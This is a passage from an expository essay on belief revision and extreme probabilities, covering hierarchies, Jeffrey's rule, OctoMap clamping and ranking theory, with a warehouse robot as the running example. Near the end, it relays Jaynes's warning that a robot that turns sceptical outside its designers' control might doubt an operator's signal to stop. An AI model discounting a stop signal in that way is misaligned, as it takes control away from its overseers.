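Hammond compares Popper functions and lexicographic hierarchies with a third system, which stores the log-odds between each pair of possibilities and allows them to be plus or minus infinity. In decibels, the robot's initial beliefs are:

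- clear against pallet: +∞
- clear against spill: +∞
- pallet against spill: 9.5 dB

Hammond proves that the three systems are equivalent if there are finitely many possibilities, the conditional probabilities are defined for every condition except a contradiction, and no possibility has a positive probability in more than one distribution of the hierarchy. Any state of belief in one system then corresponds to exactly one in each of the others.

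To get a conditional probability from the hierarchy, we find the first distribution that gives the condition a positive probability and use the ordinary ratio there. To get the log-odds of two possibilities, we condition on one or the other being true and take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Given "pallet or spill", the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, so the log-odds are 9.5 dB.

To recover the hierarchy from log-odds, we first find the possibilities that are not infinitely less likely than any other. Here only "clear" qualifies, so it makes up the first distribution. We then remove it and repeat the search among the rest. Neither "pallet" nor "spill" is infinitely less likely than the other, so both belong to the second distribution. The softmax converts their log-odds into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

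The single distribution of 1, 0 and 0 does not contain this information. It would be the same if the robot thought that spills were nine times as common as pallets, and the ratio of their probabilities would still be 0 / 0. Storing one log-odds score for each possibility doesn't help, because "pallet" and "spill" would both have a score of minus infinity, and the difference between those scores is undefined. Pairwise log-odds keep the information because the comparison between pallet and spill has its own entry.

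This qualifies the idea that evidence can't change a belief with infinite log-odds. If the log-odds of "clear" against "pallet" are infinite, finite evidence can't change how the two compare. But the robot can still have a finite, revisable opinion about which of two alternatives it would believe if "clear" turned out to be false.

### Where the equivalences break

Even with finitely many possibilities, assuming independence can leave an agent's new beliefs undetermined. Suppose the robot is certain that aisles A and B are both clear, and treats them as independent. It then learns that exactly one of them is blocked. The robot's hierarchy for each aisle puts "clear" first and "blocked" second, but the two hierarchies do not determine how likely it is that A is the blocked one. Hammond shows that any probability from 0 to 1 is compatible with them, even under a fairly strict definition of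 independence.

Infinitesimals can settle the question. Suppose the odds that A is blocked are ε to 1 and the odds that B is blocked are 3ε to 1, where ε is infinitesimal. Multiplying the probabilities as usual makes it three times as likely that only B is blocked as that only A is blocked. For this reason, Hammond recommends probabilities that are ratios of polynomials in a single infinitesimal. This system is much smaller than the hyperreals, and a computer can store each number as two lists of coefficients.

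Hierarchies can also represent more than Popper functions can if their distributions overlap. In Halpern's example, the first distribution makes two possibilities equally likely, and the second gives all its probability to one of them. An agent with these beliefs prefers a bet that pays $1 on the favoured possibility to the same bet on the other, but switches if the bet on the other pays even slightly more. No Popper function produces these preferences.

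The equivalence with hierarchies can also fail if an agent has conditional probabilities for only some conditions. Halpern considers four possibilities, and an agent with beliefs about four pairs of them:

- given 1 or 2, both are equally likely
- given 3 or 4, both are equally likely
- given 1 or 3, 3 is twice as likely
- given 2 or 4, 2 is twice as likely

Each belief is acceptable by itself, but together they imply that 3 is four times as likely as itself. An agent that stored only these four conditional distributions would not break any rules of conditional probability, because none of the four conditions contains another. The conflict appears only when the agent has to form a belief about all four possibilities at once.

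Halpern finds further differences when there are infinitely many possibilities. One example is a lottery that draws any whole number, with every number equally likely. A Popper function can represent this lottery. Given that the winner is 3 or 7, for instance, it assigns each a probability of 1/2. A hierarchy can't represent it, because one of its distributions would have to give every whole number the same positive probability, and the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. Infinitesimals can also represent the lottery, with a probability of ε for each number and 5ε for any set of five.

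The lottery breaks a rule called countable additivity. Each number has a zero or infinitesimal probability, so the probabilities cannot add up to 1 in the ordinary way. Halpern cites a proof by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that Popper functions again correspond to hierarchies if we require countable additivity. These hierarchies may be infinitely long, and the condition against overlap is slightly weaker.

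With finitely many possibilities, hierarchies and infinitesimals are equivalent in the sense that every state of belief in one system ranks all bets with real-valued payoffs the same way as some state in the other. With infinitely many possibilities, infinitesimals can represent more states of belief. For example, no hierarchy ranks bets on the lottery's numbers the same way as the infinitesimal probabilities do.

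### Non-dogmatism in logical induction

Logical induction avoids extreme probabilities in another way. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as a theorem prover produces results. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. It must set prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

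Each sentence's price converges to a limit. *Logical Induction* proves that if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, this limit is strictly between 0 and 1, a property called non-dogmatism. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, without spending more than $1 in total. The number of shares would grow without limit, and so would their possible payout, because no proof ever refutes the sentence. The market has to prevent this, so the price can't approach 0. The same argument for the negation shows that it can't approach 1.

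This guarantee is weaker than Cromwell's rule in one way, because it applies only to the limit. We could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23, and its sequence of beliefs would still meet the definition. The algorithm does not compute each day's beliefs by conditioning the previous day's, so a probability of 0 on one day need not persist.

In the limit, the agent can also safely condition on an undecided sentence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as an advantage of non-dogmatic beliefs, since the denominator of the conditional probability is never 0. Ordinary real numbers are enough because we can list all the sentences. But the guarantee applies only to individual sentences. The ways of settling all the undecided sentences at once are too numerous to list, so nearly all of these ways must still have probability 0.

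## How can an agent keep a near-certain belief open to revision?

An agent that conditions on a piece of evidence becomes certain of that evidence, and no later conditioning can make it less certain. Suppose the warehouse robot gets its sensor's readings over a radio link and conditions on "the sensor sent 'blocked'". A technician then reports that the link was garbling messages. The robot can't conclude that the sensor may have sent something else, because it has already given every such possibility a credence of 0.

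The robot could instead condition on "the receiver registered 'blocked'". It would then remain uncertain about what the sensor sent, and the technician's report could change its belief about that. But the designers would have to work out in advance how often the receiver garbles each message, and the robot would still be certain of what the receiver registered.

### Uncertain evidence

Jeffrey's rule lets the evidence itself stay uncertain. If an experience changes the agent's credence in E to q, its new credence in any hypothesis H is:

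new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E)

Conditioning is the special case in which q is 1. When the robot was 80% sure that the signal was "blocked", its credence in "clear" fell from 0.999 to 0.992. If the technician's report lowers q to 0.3, that credence rises to 0.997 under the same formula.

The rule assumes that the agent's credences conditional on E and on not-E don't change. This is reasonable if the radio signal is evidence about the aisle only through being evidence about what the sensor sent. The assumption fails if, for example, a metal pallet in the aisle would cause static, because then the static is itself evidence of a pallet.

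Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, describes a case where it matters how someone learns that at least one of two tossed coins landed heads. If a sign announces this, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3. If the person sees one coin land heads, without knowing which it is, while the other lands behind a curtain, the probability is 1/2. Conditioning on "at least one landed heads" gives 1/3 either way. Yablo proposes a version of Jeffrey's rule in which how an agent learns a proposition E can also change its credences conditional on E. Yablo accepts that the more orthodox solution, conditioning on everything the person saw, can also work.

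### Probabilities or factors?

Jeffrey's rule records an uncertain input as a new probability, which causes trouble when there are several inputs. Suppose the robot's credence in "clear" is 0.999 when it gets a dim camera image that could show a pallet. The image alone would lower that credence to 0.9901. The robot also hears a faint crash, which alone would lower it to 0.9090.

| How the robot records each input | Credence in "clear" after image, then crash | Credence in "clear" after crash, then image |
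|---|---|---|
| As a new probability | 0.9090 | 0.9901 |
| As a factor on the odds | 0.49975 | 0.49975 |

If the robot records new probabilities, the later input overwrites the earlier one. When the crash comes first, the image raises the robot's credence in "clear", although the image is evidence of a pallet.

In 1978, the philosopher Hartry Field proposed recording an input by its effect on the odds instead. The image divides the odds of "clear" by 10 and the crash divides them by 100, so together they divide the odds by 1,000 in either order. Field gave each input a number α, such that the input multiplies the odds by e^(2α). The image has an α of −1.15 and the crash has an α of −2.30. To combine successive inputs, one adds their α values.

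The robot can also undo an input. If it learns that the crash came from a worker's radio, it multiplies the odds by 100 and returns to 0.9901, the credence it would have had from the image alone. It can't do this if the input set the odds to zero.

The order of inputs can matter even when they concern different things. Suppose a toppled shelf would block both aisle A and aisle B, so the robot thinks the aisles are probably in the same state. It gives 0.4 to both being clear, 0.4 to both being blocked, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. One input then sets the probability that B is blocked to 0.6, and a second does the same for A. The first input has already raised the probability that A is blocked from 0.5 to 0.56, so the second raises it by only 0.04. The robot ends with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.623 for B. In the opposite order, the two figures swap. If each input instead multiplies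 the odds that its aisle is blocked by 1.5, both probabilities end at 0.656 in either order.

A defender of Jeffrey's rule can reply that the new probability is meant to reflect both the evidence and what the agent believed before. If the crash had come first, the image would have left the robot with a different credence from 0.9901, so swapping the experiences doesn't mean swapping the numbers. This is right, but it means that an agent can't store those numbers as a record of its evidence and reuse them later, whereas factors are better suited to that.

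If order should make no difference, that also affects how people should combine opinions. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider someone who is 40% confident of a claim and reads a columnist who is 80% confident of it. Splitting the difference gives 60%. They show that, under some neutral assumptions, only multiplying the odds gives the same final result whichever opinion the reader meets first. Multiplying odds of 2 to 3 by odds of 4 to 1 gives 8 to 3, or about 73%. Multiplying treats all of the columnist's confidence as evidence the reader didn't already have.

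Judea Pearl's virtual evidence avoids that assumption by storing a likelihood ratio for the input itself. If a worker mutters that something may have fallen, the robot needs to estimate only how much more likely that remark is when the aisle is blocked than when it is clear, not the probability of every remark a worker could make. If the designers have a model of workers' remarks, ordinary conditioning on the remark gives the same answer.

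A likelihood ratio is also more useful to pass on than a probability. If the worker reports being 99% sure the aisle is clear, the robot can't tell how much of that confidence comes from looking and how much from knowing that blockages are rare. The robot's prior already accounts for how rare blockages are, so it could easily count the same information twice.

### Looking twice at the same thing

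Daniel Garber objected that recording evidence as a factor that multiplies or divides the odds makes it too easy to become confident. If the robot looks at the same dim image ten times and divides the odds by 10 each time, its odds of "clear" fall from 999:1 to about 1:10,000,000, even though it has learned nothing since the first look. An agent that recorded the image as a new probability of 0.9901 would stay at that value each time it looked again.

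The mathematician Carl Wagner replied that repeated looks have a factor of 1, because they add no new information. On this view, the factor measures what the agent has learned, and the same sensory experience can have different factors at different times.

The reply works, but it makes factors harder to use. Some part of the robot has to recognise that it is looking at the same image, just as its designers had to recognise that a smear on the lens would make successive readings dependent. It is also more complicated to take inputs back. If the robot discards its first look because the camera was faulty, and then looks again with a working camera, it has to give the later look the full factor of 1/10, which that look would have lost if the first still counted.

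### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey didn't think a rational agent had to follow his rule. In a view he called radical probabilism, an agent may change its credences in almost any way. It doesn't have to become certain of anything or follow a rule fixed in advance, though it still can't raise a credence of 0.

A standard argument for conditioning is that a bookmaker could make a sure profit from an agent that revises its beliefs any other way. To do so, the bookmaker must know in advance how the agent will respond to the evidence. If even the agent can't predict how it will change its mind, the bookmaker can't plan bets that exploit the change.

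To avoid a guaranteed loss, the robot must still have a present credence equal to the average it expects for its future credence. Suppose its credence in "clear" is 0.999, but it expects its credence tomorrow to be 0.9 on average. For 99.9 cents, the bookmaker sells it a ticket that pays $1 if the aisle is clear. The bookmaker also gives the robot 90 cents in return for a payment tomorrow, in dollars, equal to its credence then. Tomorrow, the bookmaker collects this payment and uses it to buy the ticket back at the robot's new price, and so keeps 9.9 cents whatever the new credence is.

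The agent's credences should also eventually settle. If they swung between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a bookmaker could repeatedly buy tickets from the agent at the low price and sell them back at the high one. Conditioning by itself doesn't prevent this. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and thinks these equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. With probability 1, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss will move the agent's credence in each hypothesis from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3. Logical inductors don't have this problem, because their prices converge.

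To an engineer, radical probabilism can look like a strange way to design a robot. At some point, the robot's program receives a string of bits and has to take it as given. A camera sends pixels, and if the program needs likelihood ratios, an engineer has to build a component that computes them. The robot still has a boundary with its surroundings, so its designers might as well model how inputs arise there and have the program condition on them.

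This objection is convincing for sensor readings, but less so for beliefs that change through thinking. The robot may already have all the readings it needs to infer that a route is blocked, but not have finished the calculation. When it finishes, its credence changes without a new reading. Conditioning doesn't describe this change well, because an agent whose credences obeyed all the laws of probability would already have drawn the conclusion.

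Because radical probabilism permits almost any change in belief, a radical probabilist needs a way to tell a change of mind from a malfunction. For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the robot's memory could turn a probability of 0.999 into 0.001. A radical probabilist can answer that an agent should trust the results of its own continued reasoning, but not whatever its hardware stores tomorrow. But it is hard to specify what counts as the agent's own reasoning, and people can't fully do this even for themselves.

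### Confidence that builds up

Even an agent that is never certain can become so confident that it takes too long to change its mind. Suppose a reading counts as "clear" whenever the robot's sensor looks and doesn't read "blocked". Each "clear" reading adds 9.6 dB to the log-odds that the aisle is clear, so after 1,000 of them the robot is at about 9,620 dB. If a pallet then falls into the aisle, the robot needs 963 "blocked" readings before it thinks the aisle is probably blocked. At ten readings a second, that would take more than a minute and a half.

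The arithmetic is correct if the readings are independent and the aisle never changes. Both assumptions are unrealistic over 1,000 readings, and changing either can limit the robot's confidence.

The designers can start by allowing for sensor failure. Suppose a sensor is perfect when it works, but 1% of the time it gives one of the two readings at random. The probability of a "blocked" reading is then 0.995 in a blocked aisle and 0.005 in a clear one. The likelihood ratio is 199, or 23 dB, instead of infinite, so no single reading can be decisive. But if failures are independent, a thousand readings can still add up to 23,000 dB.

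When a single failure can affect many readings, repeated "clear" readings can eventually make the robot less confident that the aisle is clear. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that its sensor is permanently stuck on "clear". The first five "clear" readings add a total of 37.5 dB to the log-odds that the aisle is clear, but further ones begin to lower them. A working sensor reads "blocked" in 9% of clear aisles, so a long run without a false alarm suggests that the sensor is stuck. After 1,000 "clear" readings, the robot is almost sure that the sensor is stuck, and its credence in "clear" is back to 0.999.

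This doesn't help when the pallet falls. A single "blocked" reading shows that the sensor isn't permanently stuck, so all 1,000 earlier readings count in full again, and the robot's confidence is back above 9,600 dB.

The robot does better if its model allows the aisle to change. Suppose a clear aisle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming blocked between readings and, for simplicity, that a blocked aisle stays blocked. The robot's log-odds for "clear" then level off at about 39 dB, however many "clear" readings it gets, because something may have fallen since the last one. If a pallet then appears, three "blocked" readings in a row raise the robot's credence in "blocked" to 0.55.

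This also makes the robot more sensitive to noise. In a clear aisle, three false alarms in a row occur about once every 1,500 readings, or every two and a half minutes at ten readings a second. If the designers' estimate of how often aisles become blocked is right, 0.55 is the correct credence after such a run. If blockages are much rarer than they assumed, the robot will stop too often in clear aisles.

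### Clamped log-odds in robot maps

Robot mapping software often uses a simpler solution called clamping, which Yguel and colleagues proposed in 2007. The free program OctoMap divides space into small cubes and stores the log-odds that each cube is occupied. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues explain in *OctoMap* (2013) that if "free" and "occupied" measurements have equal weight, a cube that the robot has measured as free k times needs at least k "occupied" measurements before the map changes. They therefore use clamping. After each update, the program lowers any log-odds above an upper limit to that limit, and raises any below a lower limit to that limit.

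OctoMap keeps the natural log-odds that a cube is occupied between −2 and 3.5 (one unit is about 4.3 dB), which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97. An "occupied" measurement adds 0.85 and a "free" one subtracts 0.4. It therefore takes three "occupied" measurements to reclassify a cube at the lower limit as occupied, and nine "free" ones to reclassify a cube at the upper limit as free. Without these limits, it would take 471 "occupied" measurements to reclassify a cube that had 1,000 "free" ones.

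Hornung and colleagues use clamping because it lets the map adapt quickly when the surroundings change and because it saves memory. Five agreeing measurements are enough to bring an unknown cube to a limit, and when eight neighbouring cubes reach the same limit, the program can merge them into one larger cube. Together, clamping and merging improved compression by up to 44% in their experiments.

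OctoMap's limits on each cube's occupancy probability were chosen by experiment, for laser scans of mostly unchanging places where people sometimes walk past or doors close. Tighter limits save more memory but lose more information. In the extreme case, a single measurement takes a cube to a limit, and the map can no longer filter out noise. The same limits are still the defaults in *AbstractOccupancyOcTree.cpp*, the OctoMap source file that sets them, and in the documentation of MRPT, another robotics library. ROS's *octomap repository* lists the program as maintained, with an update in August 2026.

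Clamping brings back the order effects that factors had removed. Ten "free" measurements followed by three "occupied" ones leave a cube with a 0.63 probability of being occupied. If the "occupied" ones come first, the probability is 0.19. The program also can't reliably undo a measurement, because the clamp may have discarded part of its effect.

If the world can change, recent measurements should count for more, so some dependence on order is appropriate. But a clamped map doesn't record when each cube was last seen. A cube the robot last saw a week ago keeps the same log-odds as one it saw a second ago, whereas a model of change would make the robot less sure of the older one. Hornung and colleagues mention a later program for robot arms that adds a time stamp to each cube so it can gradually clear old ones.

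A clamped value is also a poor estimate of the actual probability. After a thousand measurements of a cube as free, OctoMap still stores a probability of 0.12 that it is occupied. This causes no problem if the robot treats every cube below 0.5 as free, which is OctoMap's default. But a robot that took a detour whenever its credence in "blocked" was above 0.05, as in the earlier collision example, would have to avoid every cube and so could not move.

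### When strong evidence suggests an error

Clamping and models of change make it easier for new evidence to reverse a confident belief. Sometimes, though, the agent should instead doubt the source of that evidence. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the robot's sensor is stuck on "blocked". The robot starts with a probability of 0.999 that the aisle is clear, the aisle doesn't change, and every reading is "blocked".

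| "Blocked" readings in a row | Credence that the aisle is blocked | Credence that the sensor is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 0.497 | 0.504 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.9997 |

A working sensor misses one blockage in ten, so even in a blocked aisle it should occasionally read "clear", whereas a stuck sensor never does. Each further "blocked" reading therefore favours "stuck" over "blocked" by about 0.5 dB. After 22 readings, "stuck" has made up its initial 10 dB deficit.

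Jaynes explains the same pattern with the factory's widgets. *Multiple hypothesis testing* adds a third hypothesis, with a prior of one in a million, that a machine has broken down and makes 99% of its widgets defective. If every widget tested is defective, the log-odds that the widgets came from the machine that makes one in three defective rise from −10 dB to 10 dB by the seventh test, and then fall. After 11 tests, the widgets more likely than not came from the broken machine. The one-in-three hypothesis gains while its main alternative is the one-in-six hypothesis, and loses once its main alternative is the broken machine. Jaynes compares the third hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which does nothing until someone needs it.

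In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes applies this to a real report. Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. With a one in five chance on each card, the expected number was about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. The result favours a real ability over pure chance by about 1,360 dB. Jaynes had put the prior for telepathy at −100 dB, so if these were the only two explanations, the report should have convinced him completely.

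But mistakes or fraud could also have produced the figures. Suppose a reader gives this explanation a prior of −60 dB and thinks it predicts the results just as well as telepathy does. The results then raise both explanations by 1,360 dB relative to chance, but don't change the odds between them. The reader ends up almost certain of error or fraud, with a credence of about 0.0001 in telepathy. More impressive results wouldn't change this if fraud could produce them just as easily. The reader would come to believe in telepathy only if its prior were greater than the combined prior of all the errors and frauds that explain the data equally well.

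This reasoning can lead people to reject a true claim. Jaynes notes that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, until a meteorite fall in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study. Jaynes and a colleague met similar disbelief when they reported that a new method of analysing signals was orders of magnitude better than the old one. People accepted it after the pair distributed free programs that let doubters test the method on their own data.

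Independent checks settled these cases after more reports from the same source had not. The robot can likewise use a second sensor that doesn't share the first one's faults. After 50 "blocked" readings, its credence in "blocked" is only 0.05. If a ceiling camera then gives a report that is 100 times as likely when the aisle is blocked as when it is clear, the credence rises to 0.84.

In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, Jaynes warns that a robot that can become sceptical without its designers' control would be dangerous, because it could suddenly turn sceptical when people told it something startling but true and important. It might also doubt an operator's signal to stop. Jaynes preferred a robot that believes what people tell it, with the designers adding hypotheses about error wherever they expect to need them. This leaves the designers responsible for anticipating the errors.

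## What can ranking functions express that probabilities cannot?

Most people would say that a robot with a credence of 0.999 in "clear" believes the aisle is clear. Probability theory has no term for this kind of belief, so we have to define it. We could say that the robot believes only what has a probability of 1, but conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so the robot could never give up a belief. Or we could say that it believes whatever has a probability above some threshold, such as 0.99, which would let it change its mind, but its beliefs could be jointly inconsistent.

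The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this problem, the lottery paradox, in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so an agent with a threshold of 0.99 believes of each ticket that it will lose. If the agent also believes whatever follows from its beliefs taken together, it believes that every ticket will lose, even though it is certain that one will win. A higher threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery creates the same paradox.

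The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking theory in the 1980s to represent both plain belief and its strength. In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (2017), he complains that economists tend to equate belief with certainty, although people often take something to be true without being certain of it.

### Degrees of disbelief

A ranking function κ gives each proposition a rank, which is either a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity. A rank of 0 means that the agent does not disbelieve the proposition, and higher ranks mean stronger disbelief. There are three axioms:

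- The sure proposition, which is true in every possibility, has rank 0.
- A contradiction has rank infinity.
- "A or B" has the lower of the two ranks: κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B)).

"A or not A" is sure to be true, so it has rank 0. By the third axiom, either A or its negation must also have rank 0, so the agent can't disbelieve both. Spohn calls this the law of negation.

To believe a proposition is to disbelieve its negation. The robot believes "clear" if "blocked" has a rank above 0. If "clear" and "blocked" both have rank 0, it suspends judgment. The two-sided rank puts this on one scale:

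τ(A) = κ(not A) − κ(A)

It is positive for belief, negative for disbelief and 0 for suspended judgment.

The rank of B conditional on A is a difference, where the conditional probability was a ratio:

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

Ranks make it easier than log-odds to combine several possibilities into one. The robot's log-odds scores were about −30 dB for a pallet and −40 dB for a spill, relative to "clear". If we count each 10 dB as one rank, a pallet has rank 3 and a spill has rank 4. "Blocked" means "pallet or spill", so the robot can give it the lower of the two ranks, 3, without converting anything to probabilities.

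### The aisle in ranks

The robot starts with rank 0 for "clear" and rank 3 for "blocked". Each "blocked" reading has a strength of 1, so it adds 1 to the rank of "clear". The robot then subtracts the lower of the two ranks from both, so that one of them is 0 again. After the first reading, the ranks are 1 and 3, and subtracting 1 from both leaves 0 and 2.

| "Blocked" readings | Rank of "clear" | Rank of "blocked" | Two-sided rank of "clear" | The robot's belief |
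|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | clear |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | clear |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | clear |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | suspends judgment |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | blocked |

The turning point is the same as with probabilities, where three readings brought the robot to about even odds. But with ranking functions, the robot has a definite belief at every step except one, and it can still lose a belief it holds.

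Like a probability of 0.5, suspended judgment can represent either indifference or ignorance, whereas a vacuous credal set represents only ignorance.

According to Huber's *Ranking Theory*, the rank of a disbelieved proposition is the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to report it before the agent stopped disbelieving it. For the robot, each reading is one such source. The unit is arbitrary, so doubling every rank would represent the same beliefs. Spohn and Matthias Hild showed in 2008 that an observer can work out an agent's ranks, apart from the unit, without offering any bets, by asking only what the agent would believe after successive changes of belief.

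Huber describes three update rules. In plain conditionalization, the agent becomes certain of the evidence and adopts its ranks conditional on it. Spohn's conditionalization is the counterpart of Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. If an experience changes the rank of E to m and the rank of its negation to n, one of which must be 0, then:

new κ(A) = min(κ(A | E) + m, κ(A | not E) + n)

For example, a worker's remark might lower the rank of "blocked" from 3 to 2 while "clear" stays at 0. A pallet's rank then falls from 3 to 2 and a spill's from 4 to 3, so a spill is still one rank less plausible than a pallet.

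The third rule, by Prakash Shenoy, takes the change in rank as its input instead of the final rank, much as Field's rule uses factors that multiply the odds. The table uses this rule, so each reading has the same input. Under Spohn's rule, the designers would have to set the rank of "blocked" to 2 after the first reading, 1 after the second and 0 after the third.

### Belief without certainty

Suppose the robot believes that aisle A is clear, with a two-sided rank of 3, and that aisle B is clear, with a two-sided rank of 2. The rank of "at least one aisle is blocked" is the lower of 3 and 2, so the robot believes that both aisles are clear, with a two-sided rank of 2. The same calculation works for any number of beliefs. An agent that uses ranks therefore believes everything that follows from its beliefs taken together, and those beliefs never contradict each other.

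This remains true if belief requires a rank above 1. Spohn imagines asking someone whether they believe that Angela Merkel will be chancellor again. They say yes, but become unsure when asked whether they *really* believe it. Spohn suggests that the second question has raised the threshold. With a threshold of 2, the robot would believe "clear" only before its first reading. At any finite threshold, beliefs stay consistent and closed under conjunction, whereas a probability threshold below 1 does not guarantee this.

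Ranks avoid the lottery paradox, but an agent that treats all the tickets alike can't believe that its own ticket will lose, which many people would say they believe. "One of the tickets will win" has rank 0, so at least one ticket must have rank 0 for winning. Since the agent treats the tickets alike, they all have rank 0, so it suspends judgment about each one and doesn't contradict itself.

Huber has also proved a converse. Under certain assumptions, an agent's degrees of disbelief must follow the ranking axioms and update rules if its beliefs and conditional beliefs are to stay consistent and closed under logical consequence through any finite series of experiences. This is a good argument for ranks if we want beliefs to be closed in this way. Someone who thinks the lottery shows that reasonable beliefs needn't be closed under conjunction can reject that requirement.

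### Revising beliefs more than once

Spohn originally aimed to repair a theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. In this theory, known as AGM after their initials, an agent has a set of beliefs ordered by how reluctant it is to give each one up. When new information contradicts these beliefs, the agent gives up the ones it holds least firmly until the rest are consistent with the information.

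AGM has eight postulates for revision. Among other things, they require the agent to accept the new information, and to remain consistent unless that information is contradictory. If the information doesn't conflict with the agent's existing beliefs, the agent must keep them all.

Huber gives an example that the theory can't handle. Sophia believes, in increasing order of firmness, that Wednesday will be sunny, that Tuesday will be rainy and that weather forecasts are always right. On Monday, she hears a forecast of rain for both days, so she gives up her belief in a sunny Wednesday. Then Tuesday turns out sunny, so either forecasts are not always right or she misheard this one. AGM can't determine which belief she should give up, because the first revision gave her a new set of beliefs but no new ordering of their firmness.

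Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added rules for repeated revision in 1997. An agent now orders all possibilities by plausibility and updates this ordering too. Four requirements apply:

- Possibilities in which the new information is true keep their order among themselves.
- Possibilities in which it is false also keep their order among themselves.
- If a possibility in which it is true was more plausible than one in which it is false, it stays more plausible.
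- If it was at least as plausible, it stays at least as plausible.

These rules do not determine how far the possibilities that fit the information should move up. Lexicographic revision puts all of them ahead of all the others, while natural revision (also called minimal revision) moves only the most plausible of them to the front. The choice affects what an agent can learn. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) cites a result by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets that, under suitable assumptions, an agent using lexicographic revision can always find the truth eventually, but one using natural revision sometimes can't.

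A bare ordering also can't record how much more plausible one possibility is than another. Suppose the robot stores only that "clear" is more plausible than "blocked". If a "blocked" reading leaves this ordering unchanged, the robot is in the same state as before, so further identical readings won't change the ordering either. For three readings to change the robot's mind when one does not, its ordering would also have to rank possible series of readings in advance.

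Ranks record the distances between possibilities. In Huber's version of Sophia's story, after she hears the forecast, a sunny Tuesday with a wrong forecast has rank 7, and a sunny Tuesday with a misheard forecast has rank 18. When she sees the sun, both ranks fall by 7, to 0 and 11. She concludes that the forecast was wrong and still believes that she heard it correctly. She also goes back to believing that Wednesday will be sunny, though only with a two-sided rank of 1. With other initial ranks, she might have concluded that she misheard. Either way, she ends up with a full set of ranks, which she can update again if another observation contradicts her beliefs.

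Aravanis applies the Darwiche-Pearl rules to neural networks with binary inputs and outputs. Logical formulas can describe which inputs produce which outputs, so Aravanis treats a network's behaviour as a collection of belief sets and its training as a series of small changes to them. Aravanis had earlier modelled these changes with full-meet revision, which discards all old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them. The 2025 paper shows that lexicographic revision and a matching operation for removing beliefs can model the same changes while satisfying the Darwiche-Pearl rules.

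This describes training from the outside and doesn't show that networks store plausibility orderings. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, without referring to beliefs. The description also uses orderings without numerical ranks.

### Ranks as orders of magnitude

The rules for ranks resemble those for probabilities, with minima in place of sums and sums in place of products. We can derive this by supposing that each proposition's probability is roughly a small number ε raised to the power of its rank:

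P(A) ≈ ε^κ(A)

If A and B are mutually exclusive and have ranks 1 and 3, the probability of "A or B" is about ε + ε³. As ε shrinks, ε³ becomes negligible compared with ε, so "A or B" has rank 1, the minimum of the two ranks. If both have rank 1, the sum is 2ε, which still corresponds to rank 1 because the 2 becomes negligible compared with a factor of ε.

For "A and B", we multiply the probability of A by the probability of B given A. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, so:

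κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B | A)

Dividing probabilities likewise becomes subtracting ranks, which gives the definition of conditional rank. Spohn notes that these substitutions turn almost any theorem about probabilities into one about ranks.

The robot's ranks correspond to an ε of 1/10. Its initial probability of 0.001 for "blocked" is ε³, and each reading changes the odds by a factor of 10, or one rank. But 1/10 is too large for the minimum to approximate a sum of probabilities well. If ten mutually exclusive possibilities each have a probability of 1/10, and so rank 1, it is certain that one of them is true. The minimum law still gives their disjunction rank 1, which corresponds to a probability of 1/10.

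Any fixed ε has this problem if there are enough possibilities. Suppose 1,000 objects could block the warehouse aisle, never more than one at a time. Each has a probability of 0.0009, and the probability that the aisle is clear is 0.1. Each object is then about 100 times less probable than "clear", so if one rank stands for a factor of 100, each has rank 1. The possibility that any of them blocks the aisle also has rank 1, so the robot believes that the aisle is clear, even though it is blocked with probability 0.9.

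Closure under conjunction has the same weakness. A robot that believes each of 1,000 aisles is clear also believes that all of them are clear. If each aisle independently has a 0.999 probability of being clear, the probability that all are clear is only 0.37.

The minimum is exact only if ε is infinitesimal, in which case no finite number of possibilities can make up for a difference of one rank. But then ordinary readings can't make up for it either, which was also the problem with lexicographic hierarchies. If the robot's designers want ordinary readings to be able to overcome a difference in rank, they must either accept the minimum as an approximation or stop interpreting ranks as probabilities.

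Spohn recommends the second option and calls the analogy with tiny probabilities "very misleading". If disbelief meant an infinitesimal probability, belief would mean near-certainty. Spohn would bet his life on something whose probability was only infinitesimally below 1, but he would not bet it on most of his beliefs. He says he does not know how ranks and probabilities are related, and suggests developing the two theories separately until someone can explain the relation convincingly.

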